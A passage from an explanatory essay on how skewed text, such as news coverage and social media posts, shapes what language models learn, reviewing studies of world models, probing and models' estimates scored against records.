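| Cancer | 26.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Accidents | 7.8 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Homicide | 1.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 44.1 |
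| Terrorism | 0.001 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

The New York Times published about one article for every 1,600 deaths from heart disease and one for every three or four homicides. Accidents received coverage roughly in proportion to the deaths they caused, so the distortion varies widely by cause.

Our World in Data partly attributes the pattern to novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a newspaper that led with it would print the same headline every morning. Readers are also more likely to click on a story about a murder than on one about kidney disease.

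The figures for violent deaths need some caution. The homicide keywords include "shooting", "assault" and "execution", which must also have picked up articles about wars and about attacks that killed nobody. Even if two thirds of the New York Times articles in that category were irrelevant, though, homicide would still make up about 19 per cent of the remaining coverage. The terrorism figure is much less reliable. Our World in Data reports that terrorism got over 18,000 times more coverage than its share of deaths, but it rounded that share to 0.001 per cent, and the unrounded share, based on 16 deaths, gives a ratio of about 26,000. Neither ratio is very informative, because the deaths occurred in the United States while the articles could be about terrorism anywhere. They probably include coverage of Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023, since "hostage" was one of the keywords.

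Although the outlets differ politically, they resemble one another far more than any of them resembles the death statistics. A training corpus that balanced the New York Times with Fox News would have almost the same skew as either one alone.

But these studies measure the text and don't test any model. A model trained on these articles might still give the right share of deaths from heart disease if its training data also included the official figures, or it might repeat the newspapers' error. Researchers can find out by asking models for estimates and comparing the answers with records.

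### Events that never reach the news

In wartime there is often no independent register of deaths, so people who count the dead have to rely partly on the news. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which compiles one of the most widely used datasets on armed conflict, draws on news reports and on information from international organisations, charities and research centres. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, asked the program's staff how far the true number of deaths in an event might differ from the number they had recorded. The answers implied that events recorded with one death had about two on average, and that the toll for events with 100 recorded deaths was about 30 per cent higher than recorded. These figures are expert judgements rather than body counts, though the staff know the sources well.

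Other events are missing. Vesco and colleagues cite a study by Weidmann, which found that international news reported only 28.5 per cent of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. A model trained on that news would have no accounts of the other attacks, and no information about how they differed from the ones journalists covered.

Distance and censorship affect coverage too. Casolino (2020), in *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, searched 42 million records from the archives of the New York Times and three Italian newspapers. Events abroad that killed only a few people got fewer articles than the general pattern predicts, and the shortfall grew with distance. Casolino also estimated that censorship in Italy kept about three quarters of domestic deaths and suicides out of the papers during the First World War and the Fascist period. This estimate relies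 on patterns within the archives, so it is less reliable than a comparison with death certificates.

### Who posts on social media

A minority of users produce most of the material on social media, which limits how well it reflects ordinary life, even though anyone can post. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, analysed tweets from a representative sample of American adults on Twitter in the summer of 2021 and found that the most active quarter wrote 97 per cent of them. Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) gives a similar Pew figure for TikTok, where the most active quarter of users produced 98 per cent of the public videos.

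On some forums, no small group dominates. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 89,346 people had posted on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, an average of 1.53 times each. First-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts. Still, everyone who posted had some reason to, and the posts don't include people who had nothing to report.

The concentration of posting matters more because people who post a lot differ from everyone else. Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found from large national surveys that people on both Facebook and Twitter (now X) post about politics more often the more strongly they prefer one party to the other. In 2020, Democratic voters led by about 56 percentage points in political posts on Twitter. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points, although the site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic.

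The main change was that Democrats kept visiting the site but posted much less, though someone who read only the posts might conclude that American opinion had been transformed. Törnberg had to convert survey answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough numbers of posts, so the exact size of the swing is uncertain. The surveys also show that posting had become slightly less concentrated since 2020, while the total volume on each of the two sites fell by almost half.

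Writing may also give a skewed picture of people's moods. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), 40 per cent of people who wrote a joyful post said they posted less than once a week, compared with 25 to 30 per cent of those whose posts expressed other emotions. People who wrote joyful posts were also more likely to be sharing something from their own lives, while those who wrote angry ones were more often arguing for or attacking something. If frequent posters write most of the text, it probably contains less everyday contentment than their readers' lives.

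People who read this material seem to misjudge the people who write it. *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three studies. Americans thought that 43 per cent of Reddit users post severely toxic comments and that 47 per cent of Facebook users share false news. The actual shares were between 3 and 8.5 per cent. A few prolific users could easily create that impression, but so could news stories about how unpleasant social media is.

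### Web text that AI helped to write

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much, using 5.1 million pages collected by Common Crawl between 2019 and August 2026. To correct for detection errors, the researchers measured how often two AI-text detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and how often the detectors missed AI text in labelled samples.

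In August 2026, about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

The Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. They used a single detector and didn't correct for its errors, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Studying only English pages can't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Among pages that Bestvater and colleagues could date to after the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and these are not a random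 selection, according to Pew's methodology.

AI text is least common on the best-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. They found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5 per cent in the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Sites near the bottom included a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a pizza restaurant. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of American newspapers from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 per cent of articles, mostly in small local outlets. So AI text is spreading fastest where people are most likely to publish local knowledge.

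That doesn't necessarily make the pages less accurate. If a hair salon owner asks an assistant to tidy up a paragraph about opening hours, the hours still come from the owner. But when the owner asks for 500 words on why regular haircuts matter, the page adds almost nothing to what the model had already learned from other people's writing. The 24 per cent figure includes both kinds of page, and neither study checked whether the pages were correct.

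AI may also make posting more concentrated among a few people. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors and found that those who used the most AI wrote longer posts and posted more often. This is an association, so people who already posted a lot may have been quicker to adopt the tools.

The share of AI text on the web may differ from the share in a training corpus, because filters like those used for Olmo 3 could remove AI text or favour it.

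## Do models recover the world behind the text?

A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would greatly overestimate the danger of flying. Researchers can check for such copying by choosing facts that writers tend to leave out or distort, and comparing a model's answers with both the text and the world. If the answers match the world where the text doesn't, the model has learned something that simple word counts don't contain.

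### The colour of bananas

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether language models inherit reporting bias, using cases like "green banana", which appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. They asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. Of these objects, 198, including carrots and spinach, had one typical colour.

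For the single-colour objects, guessing the colour word that most often came before the object's name in the books was right 44 per cent of the time. Language models did no better. GPT-2 scored 40 per cent, and RoBERTa, the best of them, scored 43 per cent. The models' colour predictions correlated at 0.63 with the book counts but at only 0.40 with people's ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can learn.

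Those models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models, which had to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". With five worked examples in the prompt, the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 20, 32, 54 and 82 per cent on the single-colour objects. The largest version of Google's PaLM scored 81 per cent. The predictions of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models also agreed more closely with people than with the book counts.

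Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned that writers rarely use words such as "most" to introduce an unusual colour. A less interesting possibility is that the models' training text contained longer passages that state the colour outright. The counts could have missed these because they covered only colour words right next to the object's name, and were taken from books and Wikipedia rather than the training text itself. Either way, the result contradicts the earlier claim of an inherent limit, at least for colour.

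Training on pictures helped too. Paik and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict objects' colours from the internal activity of several models. With CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, the predictions for new objects correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model.

### What captions leave out

Models usually receive images with captions, which also leave things out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* points out that someone who photographs a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that there are 37 people in the picture. The researchers expected captions to say little about where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after.

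To check, they searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for phrases such as "right of". The search also found "right of way", so they examined 100 matches of each kind by hand and adjusted the totals. They then tested models on each skill, mostly by asking them to choose the correct caption for a picture. They tested several sizes of OpenCLIP, which learns from LAION by matching pictures to captions.

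| Skill | Share of LAION captions (%) | Small OpenCLIP model (% correct) | Larger OpenCLIP model (% correct) | OpenAI's o1 (% correct) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 | 97.6 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 1.7 | 43.4 | 60.0 | 88.2 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 64.7 | 25.0 |
| Before and after | 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 97.0 | 50.0 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of the captions. The OpenCLIP models did worse than guessing on negation because they tended to ignore the word "not". Pairs of expert annotators got everything right.

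Making OpenCLIP bigger did not solve the problem. The researchers compared 32 versions, trained on collections of 80 million to two billion images. More computing did not improve the models' handling of spatial relations or of before and after, and it improved negation very little. Counting improved, but the trend implied that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that English speakers are not the only ones who leave these details out.

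Asking people for the missing information worked much better. The researchers gave annotators the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the instructions for COCO, an older caption collection, 2 per cent of the captions included a negation and 2 per cent said something about before or after. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, these shares rose to 52 and 44 per cent. Annotators asked only for counts and positions still said almost nothing about before or after.

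There is less evidence that better captions produce better models. The researchers could not afford to build a large training set from their own instructions, so they took counting questions from an existing collection and mixed them in at the rate their annotators had achieved. After further training on 26,000 of these examples, the model LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.4 per cent on counting, up from 49.8. The same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 50.7. The researchers did not run this experiment for the other three skills.

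The paper's title also claims more than its results support. The scaling trends come from one family of models, and o1, a 2024 model, nearly solved two of the four tests. OpenAI has not published details of o1's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its success came from size and how much from data collected to fill such gaps. Negation was still hard for every model tested.

Colour may have been an easier case because it carries over from one object to another. The researchers note that black shoes and a black horse look roughly the same colour, while "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". A model can therefore learn a rarely mentioned colour from other objects, but it needs more direct examples to learn what "before" looks like.

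### Unlikely and impossible events

Advice often depends on judging what could happen. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can do this, using pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. They added up the log-probabilities a model gave to the tokens in each sentence, and counted the model as correct if the more plausible sentence had the higher total.

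Five models ranked possible events above impossible ones, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher", in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models ranked the likelier event higher in only 74 to 84 per cent of pairs. People's average ratings gave the right order in 95 per cent of those pairs and in every pair with an impossible event. That perfect score is partly due to the method, which excluded participants who did not rate the possible events clearly higher. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people.

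In these pairs the possible event was also the typical one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by comparing sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible but fits the topic of cars. All 35 base models tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and the pattern was the same in Mandarin.

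Michaelov and colleagues also followed a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. The models, especially the larger ones, got better at most of the comparisons as training went on, but they never did better than chance on this one. They seem to rely partly on whether a word fits the topic, which usually works because people tend to stay on topic.

This result is narrow. The test used just 154 pairs of English sentences, covering one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living thing can do. More importantly, it measured only which word a base model would predict. An assistant asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket might answer correctly even if the underlying model still gives "brake" the higher probability. The finding does show that a model can give a sentence a high probability because it sounds right for the topic,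 even if the sentence describes something that could never happen.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. In a method called probing, they run many texts through the model, record its activations at one layer, and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict some fact about each text from them. They then test the probe on new texts. Kauf and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. They kept both versions of a sentence together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not succeed by having seen one of them during training.

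The main pitfall is that the probe may learn the task itself. Suppose a model reads a list of instructions for a robot and its activations merely preserve that list. A capable enough probe could compute the robot's final position from the list, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model had been tracking the robot's position.

*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Charles Jin, then a doctoral student at MIT, dealt with this problem. Jin trained a language model on simple robot-control programs and used a probe to read the robot's position and direction from the model's activations. He then changed what the instructions meant. If the probe had been computing the robot's movements itself, it should have worked as well with the new meanings as with the old ones. It didn't, which suggests that the model had been tracking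 the robot under the original rules.

Another check is to probe an untrained network of the same design, since any success there must come from the probe or the input. Even if a trained model's activations contain the information, the model may not use it. Researchers can test this by editing the activations and seeing whether the predictions change to match.

The best-known probing study used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks on transcripts that listed only where each piece was placed. The networks learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from their activations, although the networks had never been shown a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retested two of these networks, one trained on artificial games and the other on championship games. Both did well on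 the original tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the network trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed at once, probably because experts' games contain too few of the positions that poor moves lead to.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, helps to explain how a network can play legally without an accurate board. The researchers took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had pieces of the wrong colour, yet they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to choose the next move, which was all their original training rewarded.

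Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in language models trained on ordinary text. They found that probes could place cities and landmarks on a world map and order events by date. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites the map as an example of a concept that corresponds to simple directions in a model's activations. The text had described places one at a time, so training must have combined many separate remarks. Although a probe can read the map from the activations, the model may not use it to answer questions about travel.

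### A street map learned from directions

Manhattan makes a good test because researchers know its street map. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them. Each training sequence gave the two points and then a list of directions, such as north or south-east, but no map. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from slight variations on them, and a third from random walks through the streets.

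All three networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys. The researchers then drew the street map implied by the third network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

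The researchers showed the practical consequences by adding detours. At each turn, they had some chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of journeys the network still completed with valid directions.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
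| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A model can predict well and still represent the world poorly, as a simplified version of the game Connect 4 shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full. In most situations, many different states of the world likewise allow the same next step, so a model can score highly on next-step prediction despite serious errors in how it represents the world. These errors become visible in less common situations or over a longer series of steps.

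Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activations at each intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the current activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this gave the right answer at least nine times out of ten.

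They also tested whether the network used these patterns. When it reached an intersection, they subtracted the pattern for that place and added the pattern for another, where a different turn led to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that was right for the new place. When they added the pattern for a random intersection instead, it did so in only 8 per cent of trials.

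The network therefore had an accurate map but sometimes misidentified its position on it. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On unusually long journeys, the pattern for the true position weakened, and the pattern for a wrong one could replace it. The journeys used to draw the strange map typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with nine in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position after each move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Many mix-ups were harmless because intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns.

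The original criticism holds up better for the networks trained on efficient routes. The same method reliably identified only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on varied routes. Both had learned the general direction of the destination, which is enough for an ordinary trip. The varied-route network was as large as the random-walk one, so size can't explain the difference. The random walks supplied nearly three times as many training tokens, which could explain part of it, but they also included turns that a sensible driver wouldn't make.

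### Orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict the planets' paths before they understood gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity, the same force that makes apples fall and causes tides. Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions.

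They then gave the network some further training in predicting the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

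The test may have been somewhat unfair, because a small planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it does. The network had only the positions, so it had little information about the planet's mass. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

The network's design was partly to blame. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues point out that it divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together. A network can hardly learn a law that depends on distance without a good measure of distance. They represented positions as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. On a simpler set of orbits, their network then learned to fit an ellipse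 to the path so far and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force.

The network could therefore predict the same orbits accurately using at least two different internal accounts of them, and the designers' choices determined which one it learned. The designers could recognise Newton's law because they already knew it. Someone training a model on records of restaurants, marriages or illnesses has no such formula to look for.

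### When a case departs from the usual

Practical writing often resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks. A guide to opening a restaurant lists the steps in a sensible order and rarely explains how to recover from taking them out of order. A model that has learned mainly from such guides might advise well on a standard lease but badly if the landlord dies during the negotiations. Reporting bias may help here, since people are more likely to post on a forum when something has gone wrong.

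The way a person describes a case can also matter. Vafa and colleagues gave language models clues about the seating of three people. When the clues settled the whole arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. They also compared sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 should have accepted the same further statements after either set, but it often did not, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Newer models may do better, but the same check would be useful for advice. If the woman with 60,000 in savings gives the same facts in another order and gets a different recommendation, at least one of the recommendations does not follow from her situation.

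A good answer about a typical restaurant is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer well about an unusual one. For most subjects people ask about, probes can't show whether a model has recovered the world behind the text, because a probe needs examples labelled with the truth. The Manhattan study had a complete street map to supply those labels. Nobody has an equivalent for the restaurant trade, so researchers have to compare models' estimates with whatever figures exist.

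## Models' estimates and forecasts scored against records

Governments and companies publish many of their figures, so a model that gives the right rate of diabetes in the United States may only be repeating a figure from its training data. Researchers therefore test whether a model can estimate by asking it for unpublished figures or future outcomes.

### Averages that nobody had written down

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 178 figures calculated from three datasets: job advertisements from the recruitment site Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and NHANES, a US government health survey. A few are overall averages. For the rest, a program picked up to three characteristics at random and kept only the people, firms or jobs that had them. One is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain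 level. Probably nobody had published that figure before, though the average weight of all American adults is easy to look up. The program rejected combinations that hardly changed the average, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating the overall figure.

To compare accuracy across different units, such as kilograms and dollars, the researchers drew a few real cases, such as five patients, at random from the same group and checked whether the model's estimate or the average of those cases was closer to the truth. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, was closer.

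| Real cases drawn | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 37 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Company finances | 51 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| Health survey | 74 | 60 | 47 | 38 |

Five advertisements are probably a decent guide to pay, since salaries for one kind of job don't vary enormously, but one very large company can distort the average funding of 30 firms. The table therefore partly reflects how hard each average is to sample, and partly how much the model knows. Overall, Renda and colleagues describe the models' estimates as about as informative as five real cases.

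That is not much, but it can still help someone who has little else to go on. A person can combine a model's estimate with real cases by weighting each according to how much evidence it represents:

combined estimate = (k × m + n × x) / (k + n)

Here m is the model's estimate, k is the number of real cases it counts as, and x is the average of n real cases. Suppose a model estimates that small restaurants take 9,000 a week, and the woman considering the empty premises asks five owners, whose takings average 7,000. If the model's estimate counts as five cases, the combined figure is 8,000. In the tests, combining o4-mini's guess with five real cases gave a better estimate than the five cases alone about 70 per cent of the time in all three subjects. With 30 cases from the health survey, the model's guess made no difference.

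The problem is that Renda and colleagues took k from the model's stated confidence. If that confidence is as high as data from 50 real restaurants would justify, the combined figure becomes about 8,800, and the five owners have little effect on it.

### Ranges that miss the truth

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured this confidence by asking eleven models 400 questions about personality tests, jobs and health. They asked for a best estimate and a range that should contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The ranges contained it only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

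Larger models made better estimates. The typical error of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 23 per cent of the true value, compared with about 90 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning cut GPT-5.2's typical error from 71 to 37 per cent, but it had no consistent effect across the nine reasoning models. Some models looked better at the lowest reasoning setting because they answered fewer and easier questions. DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89 per cent of the questions unanswered because it used up its allowance first. Longer reasoning also produced wider ranges, but the true value fell inside them no more often. Hobor and colleagues think reasoning can't make up for a model's lack of relevant knowledge, which seems right for questions such as how many Germans score very high on conscientiousness.

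A statistical method called conformal prediction can correct ranges that are too narrow. The researchers set aside 30 per cent of the questions and divided the error on each one by the width of the model's range. They found the ratio that about 95 per cent of these results stayed below, and used it to widen the ranges on all the other questions. If the ratio is 2.5, a range of 20 to 30 per cent becomes 0 to 50 per cent. This brought most of the ranges close to the 95 per cent target, though a range as wide as the one in this example may not help anyone make a decision. The method also requires similar questions with known answers, which a person asking about one lease doesn't have.

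Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found the same problem on reasoning questions. Five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). People who answered a sample of the questions expected to be right 70 per cent of the time and were right 66 per cent. The models differed a lot in accuracy but expressed similar confidence, so a user could not have used that confidence to identify the weaker ones. Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 6 or 7 points but at least doubled their overconfidence.

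Models' accuracy also varied by subject. Hobor and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a constant guess of 50 per cent. The models came closer to the true figure on 89 per cent of the personality questions but on only 61 per cent of those from NHANES, where their median estimate was 18 per cent and the median true figure was 40 per cent. They beat the constant guess almost every time for conditions that affect fewer than a fifth of people, but only 58 per cent of the time for those that affect more than half. Part of that difference arises because a guess of 50 per cent is easier to beat when the true figure is 5 per cent than when it is 55 per cent, but this doesn't explain why the estimates were so low overall.

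In a small follow-up with four models, web search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. GPT-5.2 improved, but the improvement could be due to chance. The exact figures were not on the web, so a search could only find related ones, and a model may have used a figure for the wrong group instead of its own more accurate estimate.

### Simulated patients

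Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested four models on a base rate that matters in medical advice, the share of people with symptoms of depression. He asked each model to fill in a questionnaire as an American adult of a given race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and to give the answers that would be statistically likely for such a person. He wrote 120 of these profiles in two wordings each, and every model answered each version 30 times, producing 28,800 simulated patients in total.

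The PHQ-8 questionnaire asks people to rate eight symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 out of 24 is the usual threshold for considering treatment. Keough compared the results with NHANES data from 2005 to 2018, using only the 14,400 simulated patients who were not transgender because NHANES doesn't record gender identity. The simulated patients' average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group he could check.

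| Score | US adults (%) | Simulated patients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1 | 26.5 |
| 5–9 | 15.4 | 55.3 |
| 10–19 | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| 20–24 | 0.6 | 0 |

Overall, 18.2 per cent of the simulated patients reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5 per cent of adults in the survey. The models produced far too few healthy people and, among these 14,400 patients, nobody who was severely ill. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the survey figure, with 9.4 per cent at the threshold, but its simulated population was still unrealistic because fewer than 4 per cent of its patients scored between 0 and 4.

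Readers would not have noticed this by looking at the cases one at a time. Under the standard diagnostic rules, a depressed person must have either low mood or a loss of interest, and 97 per cent of the simulated patients above the threshold met that condition. The models reproduced differences between groups less accurately. In the survey, people on low incomes scored about two points higher than people on high incomes, but in the simulations the gap was nearly five points. Black adults scored slightly higher than white adults in the survey, but the simulated groups showed no clear difference.

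Keough chose four cheap models, the kind a company running thousands of simulations would buy, and two were already old. The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Americans reported more symptoms in 2021–2023 than before, and using those figures narrows the gaps by about one point but closes none. The prompt described a clinical assessment, and people who fill in this form at a doctor's surgery tend to score higher than people in a household survey. When Keough adjusted for this, using a rough reconstruction from published clinic figures, between a third and 60 per cent of the average gap remained.

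The models avoided both ends of the scale on the depression questionnaire, and they did the same on questionnaires about anxiety and drinking. In the survey, 75 per cent of answers about depression were 0, compared with 34 per cent in the simulations. If a model gives a healthy person a 1 on half of the eight symptoms, the total is 4 when it should be 0. Avoiding extreme answers could therefore raise the scores even if the model estimated the rate of depression accurately. The training text could also have raised them, since people who feel fine seldom write posts about it. Keough says his design cannot separate these explanations.

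### What a wrong base rate does to one person's advice

Suppose that a man tells an assistant he has slept badly and lost interest in his work for the past fortnight. Suppose also that people above the treatment threshold are four times as likely to give this description as people below it. Bayes' rule says how to combine the description with the base rate:

odds after the description = odds before it × 4

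With the survey's base rate, the starting odds are 7.5 to 92.5, or 0.08. Multiplying by four gives 0.32, a probability of 24 per cent. With the simulated base rate, the starting odds are 18.2 to 81.8, and the same multiplication gives a probability of 47 per cent. The table adds two other descriptions, one vaguer and one more informative.

| How much likelier the description is above the threshold | Survey base rate | Simulated base rate |
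|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 14% | 31% |
| Four times | 24% | 47% |
| Twenty times | 62% | 82% |

At 24 per cent, an adviser might ask whether he has a new baby or has started working nights, and suggest that he see how he feels in two weeks, whereas at 47 per cent the natural advice is to book an appointment now. An unnecessary appointment does little harm, but the same error would matter more if the next step were medication. The inflated base rate multiplies the odds by 2.7 whatever the man says, so it changes the advice most when his description is inconclusive.

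However, people who tell an assistant about low mood are not a random sample of adults. The true rate among them could easily be 18 per cent or more, which would make the inflated figure about right by accident. The same figure would be badly wrong for an employer who screened the entire staff. Keough also measured questionnaires, not advice, so nobody knows whether these models would rely on the same rate when talking to a real person.

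Underestimating the rate would do similar damage. If 40 per cent of a group have some condition and the adviser assumes 18 per cent, as in the medians that Hobor and colleagues found, the same fourfold evidence gives a probability of 47 per cent when it should be 73. Since models have erred in both directions on health, a user can't correct for the error by always lowering the model's estimate.

### Why models might underrate free countries

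*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' assessments of press freedom in 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, in which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders scores countries out of 100 using experts' assessments. All six models underestimated press freedom relative to the index. DeepSeek rated 71 per cent of countries below their index score, and ChatGPT rated 97 per cent below, by an average of about 17 points. The gap was larger for freer countries.

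Loaiza and colleagues suggest that free presses are the cause. Journalists in a free country can report every threat to a colleague and every dubious court order, so a much larger share of violations would be reported there than in a repressive country. A model that learned from those articles would then rate free countries lower than they deserve. This may well be a case of reporting bias, but the researchers offer the explanation as a belief and did not test it.

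Some of the study's results fit this explanation poorly. American journalists criticise their country's treatment of the press freely and at length, so if the explanation were right, American models should be especially hard on the United States. Instead, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rated it 8 to 10 points higher than their ratings of other countries would predict. DeepSeek rated China almost 20 points above the index. That could reflect a lack of critical text in Chinese, as the explanation implies, but a Chinese company's post-training could have the same effect.

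The growing shortfall may also have a more ordinary cause. For each extra point on the index, the models' ratings rose by only three quarters of a point on average, so the gap widened by a quarter of a point. Any rater who follows the index imperfectly will tend to produce this pattern, including one who just dislikes giving high marks. A better test would compare countries with equal index scores and check whether the models give lower ratings to those with more critical articles written about them. The index is itself a set of judgements, so it could also account for part of the disagreement.

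### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Models did better in a study of public opinion on climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income to help address climate change, but people estimated that only 43 per cent of others would. The models had to predict this estimate for each country.

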